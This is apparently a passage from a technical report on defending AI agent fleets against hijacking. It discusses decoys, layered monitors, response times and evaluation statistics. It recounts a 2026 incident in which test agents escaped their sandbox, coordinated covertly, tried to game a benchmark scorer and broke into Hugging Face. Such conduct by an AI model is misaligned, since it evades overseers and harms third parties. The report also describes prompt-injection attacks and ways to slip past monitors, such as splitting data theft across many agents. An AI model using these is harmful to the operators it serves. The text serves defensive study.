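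AgentTrap reduced the compromise rate from 95.8% to 79.2%, but six of the eight compromises it prevented involved just two of the eight attack frameworks, CAI and PentestAgent. Against the other six frameworks, compromises fell only from 35 of 36 runs to 33 of 36. The test covered one vulnerability, with three runs for each combination of framework, model and defence.

CAI and PentestAgent were also the only frameworks that gave up their API keys, in nine of the 48 runs. In some of the others, the underlying model identified the request as attempted credential theft and refused it. Strix ran its attack tools in a sandbox that could not reach the key, so the defender's deception could not extract it.

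AgentSnare's result is much stronger, although the vulnerable applications remained reachable throughout. About half of the agents' tool calls went to the decoy, and 648 of their 724 claims to have completed the task relied on evidence from it. But each run was limited to 200 tool calls, so an attacker willing to make more calls might still return to the real application.

Roh and colleagues' defence mostly diverted attacks to an isolated copy of the target. ARTEX successfully attacked the copy in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. Only 31 of the 40 original runs with the defence were valid, but ARTEX did not compromise the real target in any recorded run. The router usually identified ARTEX within about half a minute, after a median of five or six requests.

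Decoys accounted for less than half of those identifications. In 28 of the 51 valid runs, the router acted because ARTEX had sent a recognisable attack to a part of the application marked as risky. Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that used the same signals to block the client, so they say their results don't show that deflection is better than blocking. Ghifiardi's second study shows why this comparison matters, since removing the leak alone did as much to prevent exports as removing it and adding a decoy.

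Attackers can also learn to look for decoys. In *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), one attacking agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues and 19% without them.

AgentSnare still prevented every compromise when its designers tested it against an agent that looks for signs of deception. But that agent had compromised only three of the 15 applications when they were undefended, and the designers didn't repeat the test with Claude Opus 4.6, which had compromised 13. Suspicion made the agent more careful about what it reported, as 78% of its completion claims relied on decoy evidence, compared with 97% for an unwarned agent running on the same model.

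An attacker that recognises one decoy can still fall for another. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in five of those reports it correctly identified something else as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, so an operator can't assume that bait that fools one will fool the other.

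### When a healthy agent takes the bait

Ghifiardi's fourth study ran four trials with groups of attacking agents and one legitimate agent on the same service. In the first, scripts controlled all the agents, and the legitimate one did its work normally while the system cut off four attackers. Language models controlled the agents in the other three trials.

In one of these, no outsider had hijacked the legitimate agent, and its instructions already contained the correct key. It still opened the debugging page, found the canary credential, used it instead of its own key and lost its access. In another trial, the legitimate agent saw the canary credential but didn't use it. In the third, it ran out of time.

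None of the three model-driven legitimate agents managed to export the records, so it is hard to separate the effect of the decoys from the models' lack of ability. A more capable model might have used its own key without exploring, or it might have explored more. Still, one case of a legitimate agent using a decoy is enough to disprove the idea that only an attacker would use one.

Even rare mistakes of this kind can make an alarm much less informative. Let h be the share of tasks in which an attacker has hijacked the agent, t the chance that a hijacked agent touches the decoy, and f the chance that a healthy one does. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then:

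P(hijacked | alarm) = ht / (ht + (1 − h)f)

Suppose the mail fleet processes 100,000 emails, 100 of which hijack an agent, and half of the hijacked agents touch the decoy. That produces 50 genuine alarms. If healthy agents touch the decoy once in 1,000 emails, they add about 100 false alarms, so a third of the alarms are genuine. If they touch it once in 10,000 emails, they add about 10, and five out of six alarms are genuine.

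An agent touching a decoy can be good evidence of a compromise, but it isn't proof. The operator needs to measure how often healthy agents touch the decoy when running the fleet's model, and measure again after changing models.

### Where to place decoys and how to respond

*Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post, points out that a canary credential covers only the place where it was planted, so an agent that follows a custom path to its credentials will never come across it. A decoy's position also determines what kind of intruder it can reveal. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* recommends adding a fake server to the configuration file that lists an agent's tools. The fake server is meant to catch someone who has broken into a developer's computer and is reading the file for further targets. It is less suited to detecting an injected instruction to misuse a real tool.

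In the mail fleet, invented customers planted in the real table could help stop a theft as well as prove it afterwards. A legitimate task that reads the table will also retrieve these fake records, so the alarm should depend on where their details are sent. If an outgoing message contains an invented customer's address, the tool gate could hold the message.

Ghifiardi's third study measured how quickly a decoy's alarm can lead to an attacker being blocked. The test ran OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot, on Google Cloud. The attacking client had a valid access token, so only the alarm could stop it. Within 303 milliseconds of the client logging in to the decoy, the system was refusing its requests for the real records. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests afterwards. The test followed a fixed script and the timing comes from a single run, so the study shows that the mechanism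 can work quickly but doesn't show how reliably it would do so under attack.

In the fourth study, three attacking agents used the canary credential 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, and lost access when they did. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time if it has another way to reach the data.

Leaving the response to a person takes longer. In *Context bombs*, the security vendor Tracebit reports that attacking agents took a critical action in a cloud account within 14 minutes on average, which left defenders about eight minutes to respond. Tracebit proposes a decoy that also stops the attacker. The decoy is a fake secret containing a short piece of text that triggers the attacking model's safety restrictions and makes it refuse to continue. In 152 runs with five frontier models, this reduced complete takeovers of the account from 36% to 1%. The figures come from the vendor's own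 benchmark, and an attacker could use a model without those restrictions. A healthy agent that opened the fake secret might also stop working.

Healthy agents may trigger decoys, so the first automatic response should be narrow and easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's system revokes one client's access for 15 minutes. Roh and colleagues' router never moves a client back from the isolated copy, so a customer it misidentified would keep using a fake application. Roh and colleagues found no such errors when they tested an automated visitor, but it only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload files. They advise operators to keep a way to release clients.

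Revoking one agent's access also requires a way to tell it apart from the others. In the trials with groups of agents, Ghifiardi gave each agent a signed identity, so cutting off one did not affect the rest. If all four agents in the mail fleet use the same database account, the company can't revoke the tool agent's access without stopping the other three.

A time limit also creates a risk, because access returns whether or not anyone has found the cause. If the tool agent calls a honeytool, the company could suspend the agent's exports and outgoing mail for 15 minutes while someone checks the email it was working on. If the cause was an injected instruction, a copy may still be in the fleet's shared memory when the suspension ends. Ghifiardi later changed the system so that a new alert renews the revocation, but that helps only if the agent touches a decoy again.

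## When the failure of one layer is catastrophic for a fleet

Here, a layer's failure is catastrophic if it leads to serious, irreversible harm before any other layer acts. For example, suspending the tool agent for 15 minutes does not help if the customer table has already left the company.

Suppose the mail filter misses the invoice email. Another layer can still prevent the theft, but it has to cover this kind of attack, keep working after the filter fails, receive enough evidence to raise an alarm, and act before the harm is complete. One failure is therefore enough under any of four conditions:

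- no other layer covers the attack;
- the other layers depend on something that has also failed;
- the harm is faster than the response;
- the evidence is so thin at each monitor that none of them raises an alarm.

The conditions can also combine. If the tool gate has no rule against the attack and the network sensor reacts too slowly, the table leaves the company even though the two layers fail for different reasons.

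### No other layer covers the attack

An operator can test whether detectors back each other up by removing them one at a time and repeating the attacks. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Attestation is All You Need* on AEGIS, their system for monitoring agents on high-performance computing clusters, which are groups of powerful machines that many research teams share.

AEGIS gives each agent a profile that specifies the files it may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and the agents it may exchange data with. A program on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends a signed report to a central verifier, by default once a second. If a report shows that the agent has violated its profile, AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

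Li and colleagues simulated four attacks. In three, hidden instructions reached an agent through a shared file, a temporary folder open to other users' jobs, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents worked together to smuggle data out.

| Checks in use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| All four specialised checks | 4 of 4 |
| No limits on data volume | 3 of 4 |
| No detection of sensitive files | 3 of 4 |
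| No comparison of activity across agents | 3 of 4 |
| No search for known injection phrases | 3 of 4 |
| Only basic rules on file locations | 0 of 4 |

With every check running, AEGIS detected all four attacks in this test. But the checks did not back each other up, so each removal let through exactly the attack that matched the missing check. The search for known phrases, the only check that caught the attack through the compromised tool, is off by default.

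The simulation may understate how much the checks overlap in practice, because Li and colleagues designed it to isolate what each check contributes. When they ran the attacks on a real machine, three of the four broke more than one kind of rule. The fourth, through the temporary folder, broke only the network rules, so AEGIS would probably have missed it without them.

The mail fleet's operator could start with a similar count on paper, listing the layers that might stop each harmful action:

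| Harmful action | Layers that might stop it |
|---|---|
| The fleet emails the customer table to a stranger | Mail filter, tool gate, network sensor |
| The fleet grants an unjustified €190 refund after a politely worded complaint | Refund detector |
| The email tool secretly copies messages to an attacker | Network sensor |

A stack could pass a test of all three and still miss two of them after a single failure. That matters more for the copied messages, which the company can't recall, than for a single refund. But if the refund detector fails permanently, nothing else limits how many refunds an attacker collects.

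### The layers share a dependency

All of AEGIS's checks run in the same verifier. The verifier was working in every run of the removal test, so the test can't show what would happen if the verifier failed. Li and colleagues assume that attackers cannot take over the verifier, the core of the operating system, the program that collects the reports or the scheduler that suspends jobs. If any of these assumptions is wrong, several checks could fail at once, even if they overlap perfectly.

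The mail fleet has similar dependencies:

- **Gateway.** One tool gate checks every call, so it is a single point of failure, like the engine in Parallax.
- **Identity service.** An attacker who can issue valid credentials can impersonate any agent, including the reviewer.
- **Log.** If agents can edit the log, every monitor that reads it works from a false record, and so do the people who investigate afterwards.
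- **Orchestrating agent.** A hijacked planner can show the reviewer only the harmless steps of a plan.

A diagram of the layers can easily hide these weaknesses because it usually shows what each layer checks but not what it depends on. The operator can look for them by extending the removal test to the dependencies, and should test for false answers as well as crashes. A tool gate that blocks everything when the identity service is down stays secure if the service crashes, but it will still let an attacker through if the service wrongly identifies the attacker as a trusted agent.

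### The harm is faster than the response

Suppose the clock starts when an attack first does something a detector could flag. Another layer prevents the harm only if:

time to detect + time to revoke < time to harm

The time to revoke includes the time people spend deciding what to do. The time to harm ends when the company can no longer undo the damage, which may be long after the harmful action.

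Suppose the tool agent in the mail fleet needs five seconds to export the customer table and email it. A monitor detects the export after half a second, and software revokes the agent's access 0.3 seconds later, about as fast as in Ghifiardi's decoy test. The agent therefore loses access after 0.8 seconds, before it can send the email. If the software had to wait ten minutes for a person's approval, the agent would already have emailed the table.

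Now suppose the hijacked agent deletes the table instead, and the company keeps nightly backups for seven days where the agent can't reach them.

| Action | Time until the harm is irreversible | Automatic response (0.8 seconds) | Response by a person (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing the table to an attacker | 5 seconds | In time | Too late |
| Deleting the table, with backups out of reach | 7 days | In time | In time |
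| Deleting the table and all its backups | 5 seconds | In time | Too late |

Moving the backups out of the agent's reach extends the time available from five seconds to seven days, even if detection does not improve. The company would still lose the changes made since the last backup, and its staff would have to work without the table until they restored it.

Detection within half a second can still be too late to protect a small secret. On the real machine, AEGIS detected each attack after about 500 milliseconds. By then the agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, and 50 bytes is more than enough for a password. The same attacks sent almost identical totals in the simulation, so the thefts may have been complete before AEGIS detected them. When Li and colleagues had AEGIS report every tenth of a second, detection took 50 milliseconds, and the verifier's processor use rose from about 0.04%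 to 0.44%.

### Each monitor receives too little evidence

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a NIST request for information, describes a fleet in which a person approves a step called "Update customer record". The approval screen shows the first agent's stated aim, but not that a second agent will call a payment service, a third will change a financial database and a fourth will send notifications. Expanding the details for one agent reveals only that agent's tools, so no single view shows the whole chain.

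The example is a scenario, not a recorded attack. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, and a specialist in agent systems reviewed them. But the same problem can arise with automatic monitors that each watch one agent.

Suppose a larger company runs many copies of the tool agent and raises an alarm if any copy reads more than 100 customer records in an hour. One hijacked copy that stays at the limit needs 100 hours to read a table of 10,000 records, but 100 hijacked copies splitting the table need only one hour. If 1,200 copies are hijacked, each has to read only eight or nine records in that hour, which looks like normal use.

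Adding up the readings can recover the signal. Suppose each hijacked agent's activity is 0.3 standard deviations above normal, where a standard deviation measures how much a healthy agent's activity usually varies. A monitor that alerts at 3 will rarely flag any of them. If the agents vary independently, combining n of them multiplies the excess by n but the random variation only by √n, so the combined excess is:

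0.3 × n / √n = 0.3√n standard deviations

The total for 100 hijacked agents is 3 standard deviations above normal, which is enough for an alarm, but the total for four is only 0.6. The monitor also has to combine the right agents. If it combines a whole fleet of 1,000 that includes the 100 hijacked agents, the total is less than one standard deviation above normal.

AEGIS looks for a more specific pattern, raising an alarm if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards. Without this check, AEGIS missed the attack in which two agents worked together, because neither agent's behaviour was suspicious alone. But healthy agents also share files, so the rule needs a list of permitted exchanges. Li and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, but a test that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Only one of their six legitimate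 workflows involved more than one agent.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although no outsider had hijacked the agents, the incident is relevant to assume-breach design because a large group of agents acted against their operator's intentions from inside its systems.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and got software packages from a shared internal installation of Artifactory. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, did most of the damage.

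Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a slightly different conclusion, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

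Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warnings before the attack and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
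| 5 July | After the package service fails, responders find that agents had gained administrator control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
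| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These counts come from large but incomplete records. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions.

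Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in a timeline of about 17,600 recovered actions, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nearly 7,700 of those actions took place on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds over the day.

At OpenAI, the sandbox, the restrictions on outgoing traffic and the separation between agents all failed. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production machines and gained full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

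Some protections worked. Hugging Face's systems denied one agent's requests for wider access, and a change that agents made to a private repository never reached production. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models or datasets.

### The alarms and the time to containment

Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses a language model to sort security signals, and a correlation between several signals raised the alarm. The disclosure doesn't give the time of this alarm, but it says the attackers moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, forum user skybrian quotes the company's estimate that the agents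 were inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days.

OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert between 5 and 19 July, so its monitoring apparently played no part in ending the attack. The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

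Full containment took longer. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload using models from the research model's family, but it found and stopped one more on 29 July.

### Which conditions applied

The incident is the clearest evidence here that a shared dependency is dangerous. OpenAI intended the package service to supply software, but the agents also used it to reach the internet and exchange messages, so its failure removed their isolation from both the outside world and each other. OpenAI's other network controls blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agents could still get out through the package service.

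The message board also made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

At Hugging Face, the harm happened faster than the response. One of its production machines disclosed internal configuration data three minutes after agents uploaded a malicious dataset, and production credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after that. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

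OpenAI had much more time. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test. The delay came from the decision to let the test continue. Better detectors would have helped only if their alerts had led someone to stop the test.

OpenAI also lacked a layer that might have recognised the agents' intentions, because it had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding rather than on research tests like this one. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company developed the monitor further after learning what to look for, so the claim may overstate how well the monitor would have performed in July. An alert would also have helped only if it had led to a different response from the one on 27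 June.

A lack of clear evidence was a problem mainly for Hugging Face. The training organisation SANS reports that the agents' early exploration produced a series of signals, each too weak to prompt staff to investigate. This helps explain why the alarm depended on combining them. The same activity was much easier to observe at OpenAI, where tens of thousands of messages had accumulated in one service.

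In the incident, the failure of one shared service removed two protections that were supposed to be separate, and the layers that still worked reacted after the agents had taken private code and data. The incident doesn't show that one layer's failure is enough by itself, because the agents also had to exploit weaknesses at a second company and OpenAI missed several chances to stop them.

### What it costs to remove each condition

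For irreversible actions, an operator can require at least two layers that each stop the action and use different evidence. Repeating the removal test after every major change would show whether this is still true. Ten layers require ten tests for single failures and 45 for pairs, and each test has to cover every attack. The extra layers also take up computing power and staff time. In simulations, AEGIS slowed a mixed workload by 1.1% with ten agents and 4.0% with 500. Additional false alarms may be a bigger burden, especially if any layer can block an action by itself.

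Removing shared dependencies usually means giving up some convenience. Each agent needs its own credentials, and the detectors need credentials and logs that the agents' machines can't reach. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. It has to maintain both layers, and a shared flaw could still defeat both.

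An operator can respond faster by letting software suspend agents without waiting for a person. If a detector wrongly flags one in 500 emails and the fleet handles 1,000 a day, suspending the whole fleet for 15 minutes after each false alarm would halt it for half an hour a day. Narrower suspensions or short delays to outgoing mail would disrupt less work.

Under OpenAI's new rules, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A response within an hour would have been fast enough if the process had started on 8 July, but too slow on the morning of 11 July, when the agents had shared Hugging Face's credentials within half an hour of uploading the dataset. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't respond.

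Fleet-wide limits can slow an attack that leaves only thin evidence, even if no monitor recognises it. If all the agents together may read only 500 customer records an hour, stealing 10,000 takes at least 20 hours, however many agents take part. However, a busy day could exhaust the limit, and so could one hijacked agent, which would stop the others from working. Decoys can also help, because a single use of a fake credential can be a strong signal without being combined with other evidence. SANS recommends using decoys widely, and OpenAI plans to add some to its research systems. They have the weaknesses found in the decoy experiments, including that agents that haven't been hijacked may use them too.

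Combining evidence from the whole fleet creates a new component that every agent depends on, such as AScope's single supervisor model. Li and colleagues also say their single verifier is not yet suitable for systems with thousands of machines. If the mail fleet's monitor fails, the company loses its ability to detect coordinated attacks, but the agents still can't email the customer table to a stranger as long as the address rule can block messages on its own.

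## What tests can show without a record of live attacks

Suppose the mail fleet runs for a month and no detector raises an alarm. Perhaps nobody attacked it, or attackers sent 50 hostile emails and every detector missed them. If the stack detects each attack with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that k attacks raise no alarm is (1 − d)ᵏ. At d = 90%, 50 attacks would almost certainly raise at least one alarm. At d = 1%, they would raise none about 61% of the time. The company knows neither d nor k, so it can't tell whether there were no attacks or the detectors missed them.

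Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. It describes recent intrusions in which attackers had AI do the hands-on work. In most of them, the attackers' own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring revealed the AI's role, not anything the victims had in place. The victims may still have noticed the intrusions without recognizing that AI was involved.

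### The live record by late 2026

The best public evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from searches of the web. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for well-known injection phrases. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and people then checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to guide AI systems or keep them away. A small number aimed to steal data, and some told the reader's AI assistant to delete all the files on the machine. Google judged these malicious attempts unsophisticated, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The study does not give the counts behind this increase.

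In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 known phrases. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400 injections. Site operators had planted most of the injections found in the crawl, often to keep AI systems from using their content. The most common template only asked for random numbers.

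They also tested whether the injections worked, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. An operator who strips formatting before an agent reads a page may therefore remove cues that help the model resist the injections.

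Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss a politely worded request to resend a customer list. They also did not cover private email, where the mail fleet is exposed.

Check Point, a security vendor that can observe some of its customers' traffic, found that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, while detections of short ones stayed stable. In its summary of 14 July, Check Point Research says this suggests that indirect injection is becoming more relevant in practice, because injected documents and web pages tend to be long. But the figure counts prompts that a detector flagged, so it could also have risen because customers' agents were reading longer documents, which give a detector more text to flag by mistake.

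Honeypots offer a different kind of record. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr (2024) put deliberately vulnerable servers online. To identify AI attackers, the servers presented hidden instructions that an AI might obey and timed the responses. In about three months, they logged 8,130,731 hacking attempts, eight of them potentially by AI agents. That count is now mainly of historical interest because, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, developers increasingly build models and the software around them to resist such instructions. If the experiment were repeated, it could count fewer AI attackers even if their number had grown.

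Pasquini and colleagues designed honeypots that don't depend on the attacker obeying instructions. One fake service demands a written change record before it releases credentials, and the defender identifies the model from its writing style and any name it gives. Across 15 models, this method identified the right one about 90% of the time. The researchers ran the attacks themselves, so the result shows what a honeypot could log but doesn't measure how many AI attackers there are. An attacker that recognises the honeypot and leaves will barely appear in the log.

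Individual incidents are often hard to verify. Fokou recounts a case much like the invoice email, in which one malicious sentence in a supplier's invoice led an AI assistant at a Fortune 500 company to send the company's client database to an outside server. Fokou doesn't name the company, and the source is an article on the website MarkAICode.

None of this gives the rate at which attacks reach private fleets or the share of those attacks that get past every layer. An operator can at least run tests to estimate that share.

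### Fixed attack sets and red teams

The easiest test to run uses a fixed set of inputs labelled as hostile or harmless. It gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for those inputs, and it lets an operator compare a new version of a detector with the old one.

Choosing the harmless inputs takes as much care as choosing the hostile ones. Most of the matches in Google's naive search were research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only about half of their 31,206 matches. For the mail fleet, a realistic harmless set would include the IT department's newsletter on how to recognise hidden instructions.

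Test sets made up of single messages also leave out slow attacks. In a test described by Check Point Research, a user with no special privileges sent an agent a series of ordinary Discord messages, which gradually filled its long-term memory with notes it trusted. The agent eventually ran a malicious "system update" that it had refused before. An agent with a clean memory would have passed a test that sent the same command once.

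A red team can change its attack after each failure, unlike a test that runs a fixed set of attacks. This makes a large difference, according to work by Nasr and co-workers that Rassul and Rashid cite. Attackers who knew the defence got past all 12 systems tested, with success rates above 90%. Rassul and Rashid's own test of AgentShield falls between the two methods. They wrote 48 attacks to evade it but ran the same 48 throughout, whereas a persistent attacker would have rewritten the ones that failed.

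A red team can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, because a different team, or one with more knowledge or time, might find one. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests using cost as a rough measure of security. Under this proposal, an environment for testing AI agents would count as effectively secure if an agent told to break in had failed after spending, say, $10,000. An operator can describe a fleet's security in the same way, but should state the budget used in the test.

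### Feeding harmful calls straight to the defence

Fokou first tried to test Parallax by asking live models to do harmful things. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every time, with or without Parallax's checks running, so the test could not show whether the checks worked. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied in a brief manual trial, which gave Fokou reason not to rely on refusals.

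Fokou's alternative is assume-compromise evaluation, which leaves out the agent's model. A test program acts as a fully hijacked agent and sends harmful tool calls directly to the component that checks them. The test used 280 harmful calls in nine categories and 50 ordinary calls, such as reading files, building software and sending email. Every harmful call ran when the checks were switched off.

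Fokou tested two configurations of Parallax. In the default one, the trained classifier skips seven types of action, including writing files and sending email, because it wrongly flags too many of them. A separate language model checks those actions instead. In the maximum-security configuration, the classifier checks every action.

| Configuration | Harmful calls blocked | Ordinary calls blocked |
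|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 of 280 | Not reported |
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The three calls that got through the default configuration deleted a temporary file, sent data to a plausible-looking web address, and listed the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys. The language model had no information about the task and classified each of these ambiguous actions as safe.

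These are good results for the calls in the test, but several features of the test limit what they show. After early runs exposed gaps, Fokou added the missing file rules and 17 patterns for recognising attacks, then reported results for the improved version. If the final run reused the cases that had exposed the gaps, part of the 98.9% reflects fixes to known problems. A second set of calls, kept aside until the rules were final, would have given a fairer estimate.

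The tests are also less varied than their nine categories make them look. The categories include indirect injection, manipulation over many steps and attacks through other agents, but each case is one exact tool call. The checks mostly depend on what the call would do, not on what persuaded the agent to make it, so a harmful deletion is much the same test whether it is labelled "direct injection" or "multi-agent".

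Fokou also simulated the human approver, who gave the right answer. This tests whether a request reaches someone and whether the system obeys the reply. Real approvers may approve requests with little scrutiny. Anthropic's users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

Assume-compromise evaluation therefore supports the claim that if an agent is hijacked and proposes calls like these, the defence stops nearly all of them. It doesn't estimate how often agents are hijacked, but this is less of a drawback for a designer who already assumes that they will be.

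### Switching off layers and staging attacks

The two Parallax configurations also work as a partial removal test, since one of them switches off the classifier for seven types of action. The other stopped three more attacks but raised 18 false alarms, and the classifier may not account for all of these differences. Shell commands follow the same path in both configurations, so if the request for environment variables was an ordinary shell command, the classifier can't explain why only one configuration missed it. The language model probably gave different answers on different runs. Fokou offers the same explanation for four of the 18 false alarms and attributes the other 14 to the classifier.

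A fuller removal test would also settle whether Parallax stays safe on its fixed rules and classifier, as Fokou claims, once the language model has used up its default budget of 100 judgements a day. But in Fokou's breakdown of the blocked attacks, the language model stopped 73 and the simulated human stopped one. (The breakdown adds up to 280, although the default configuration blocked only 277.) Those 74 attacks had already got past the earlier checks. Repeating the test with the language model switched off would show how many would succeed if an attacker used up the budget.

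Removing one layer at a time, as Li and colleagues did with AEGIS, shows whether the remaining layers still stop an attack. The tester has to decide beforehand how to count a verdict such as "send this to a person for review", which stops an attack only if the system holds the action until that person answers. Testing decoys requires comparing a hardened system with decoys to an equally hardened one without them. Otherwise, the effect of hardening could be credited to the decoys, since Ghifiardi's exports stopped as soon as the leak was closed.

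All these tests can run on a copy of the fleet, but only an exercise in production shows whether the live configuration matches the copy and whether an alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday reaches someone who acts on it. For example, the company could send its own fleet a complaint containing a paragraph in white text that asks for invented customers' records to be sent to a mailbox the company controls. Parallax runs a small exercise of this kind when it checks its own sandbox at start-up.

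Exercises in production are slow and somewhat risky, so there will never be many of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues see the same trade-off in testing agents on live systems, which is more realistic but less safe and produces results that are harder to compare. They suggest keeping a stable set of tests for comparison over time and adding a changing set of live tests.

### How much zero misses can prove

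If a stack misses each harmful case with probability p, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true miss rate were higher than this limit, a test would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of producing no misses.

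| Harmful cases, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 280 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Parallax's perfect score on 280 calls is therefore compatible with a miss rate of about 1%, and its perfect score on the 25 calls labelled as multi-agent attacks with a rate of 11%. To show that joint misses are rarer than one in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 harmful test cases with no joint misses, or about 4,700 with one.

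The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. AgentShield raised none in 485 ordinary runs, for which Rassul and Rashid give an upper limit of 0.79%. They used the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious than the 3/n rule (0.62%). At a million tool calls a day, a rate of 0.79% would mean 7,900 false alarms daily. Each run was a whole task, which may involve several calls, so the rate per call could be lower.

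However, the 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times. If a task that passes once always passes, the repeats add no information, and the limit for 97 tasks is about 3%. For a fleet that handles 1,000 emails a day, that raises the limit from eight false alarms a day to about 30.

Attack sets have the same weakness when they contain many versions of a few ideas. Suppose a tester writes 30 attacks and has a language model paraphrase each one 100 times. A common approximation for the number of independent cases is:

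n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With n = 3,000, m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 cases give only as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Collecting real injections may not help much, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected.

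Even a test on 3,000 independent cases would not limit the miss rate against an attacker who adapts. The 0.1% limit applies to new cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, but an attacker doesn't choose wordings at random. Suppose the stack misses one wording in 2,000, which is within the limit. An attacker who can try 10,000 wordings on a private copy of the detectors should find about five that work. The attacker can then use one of those five in every email, and the stack would miss close to 100% of them.

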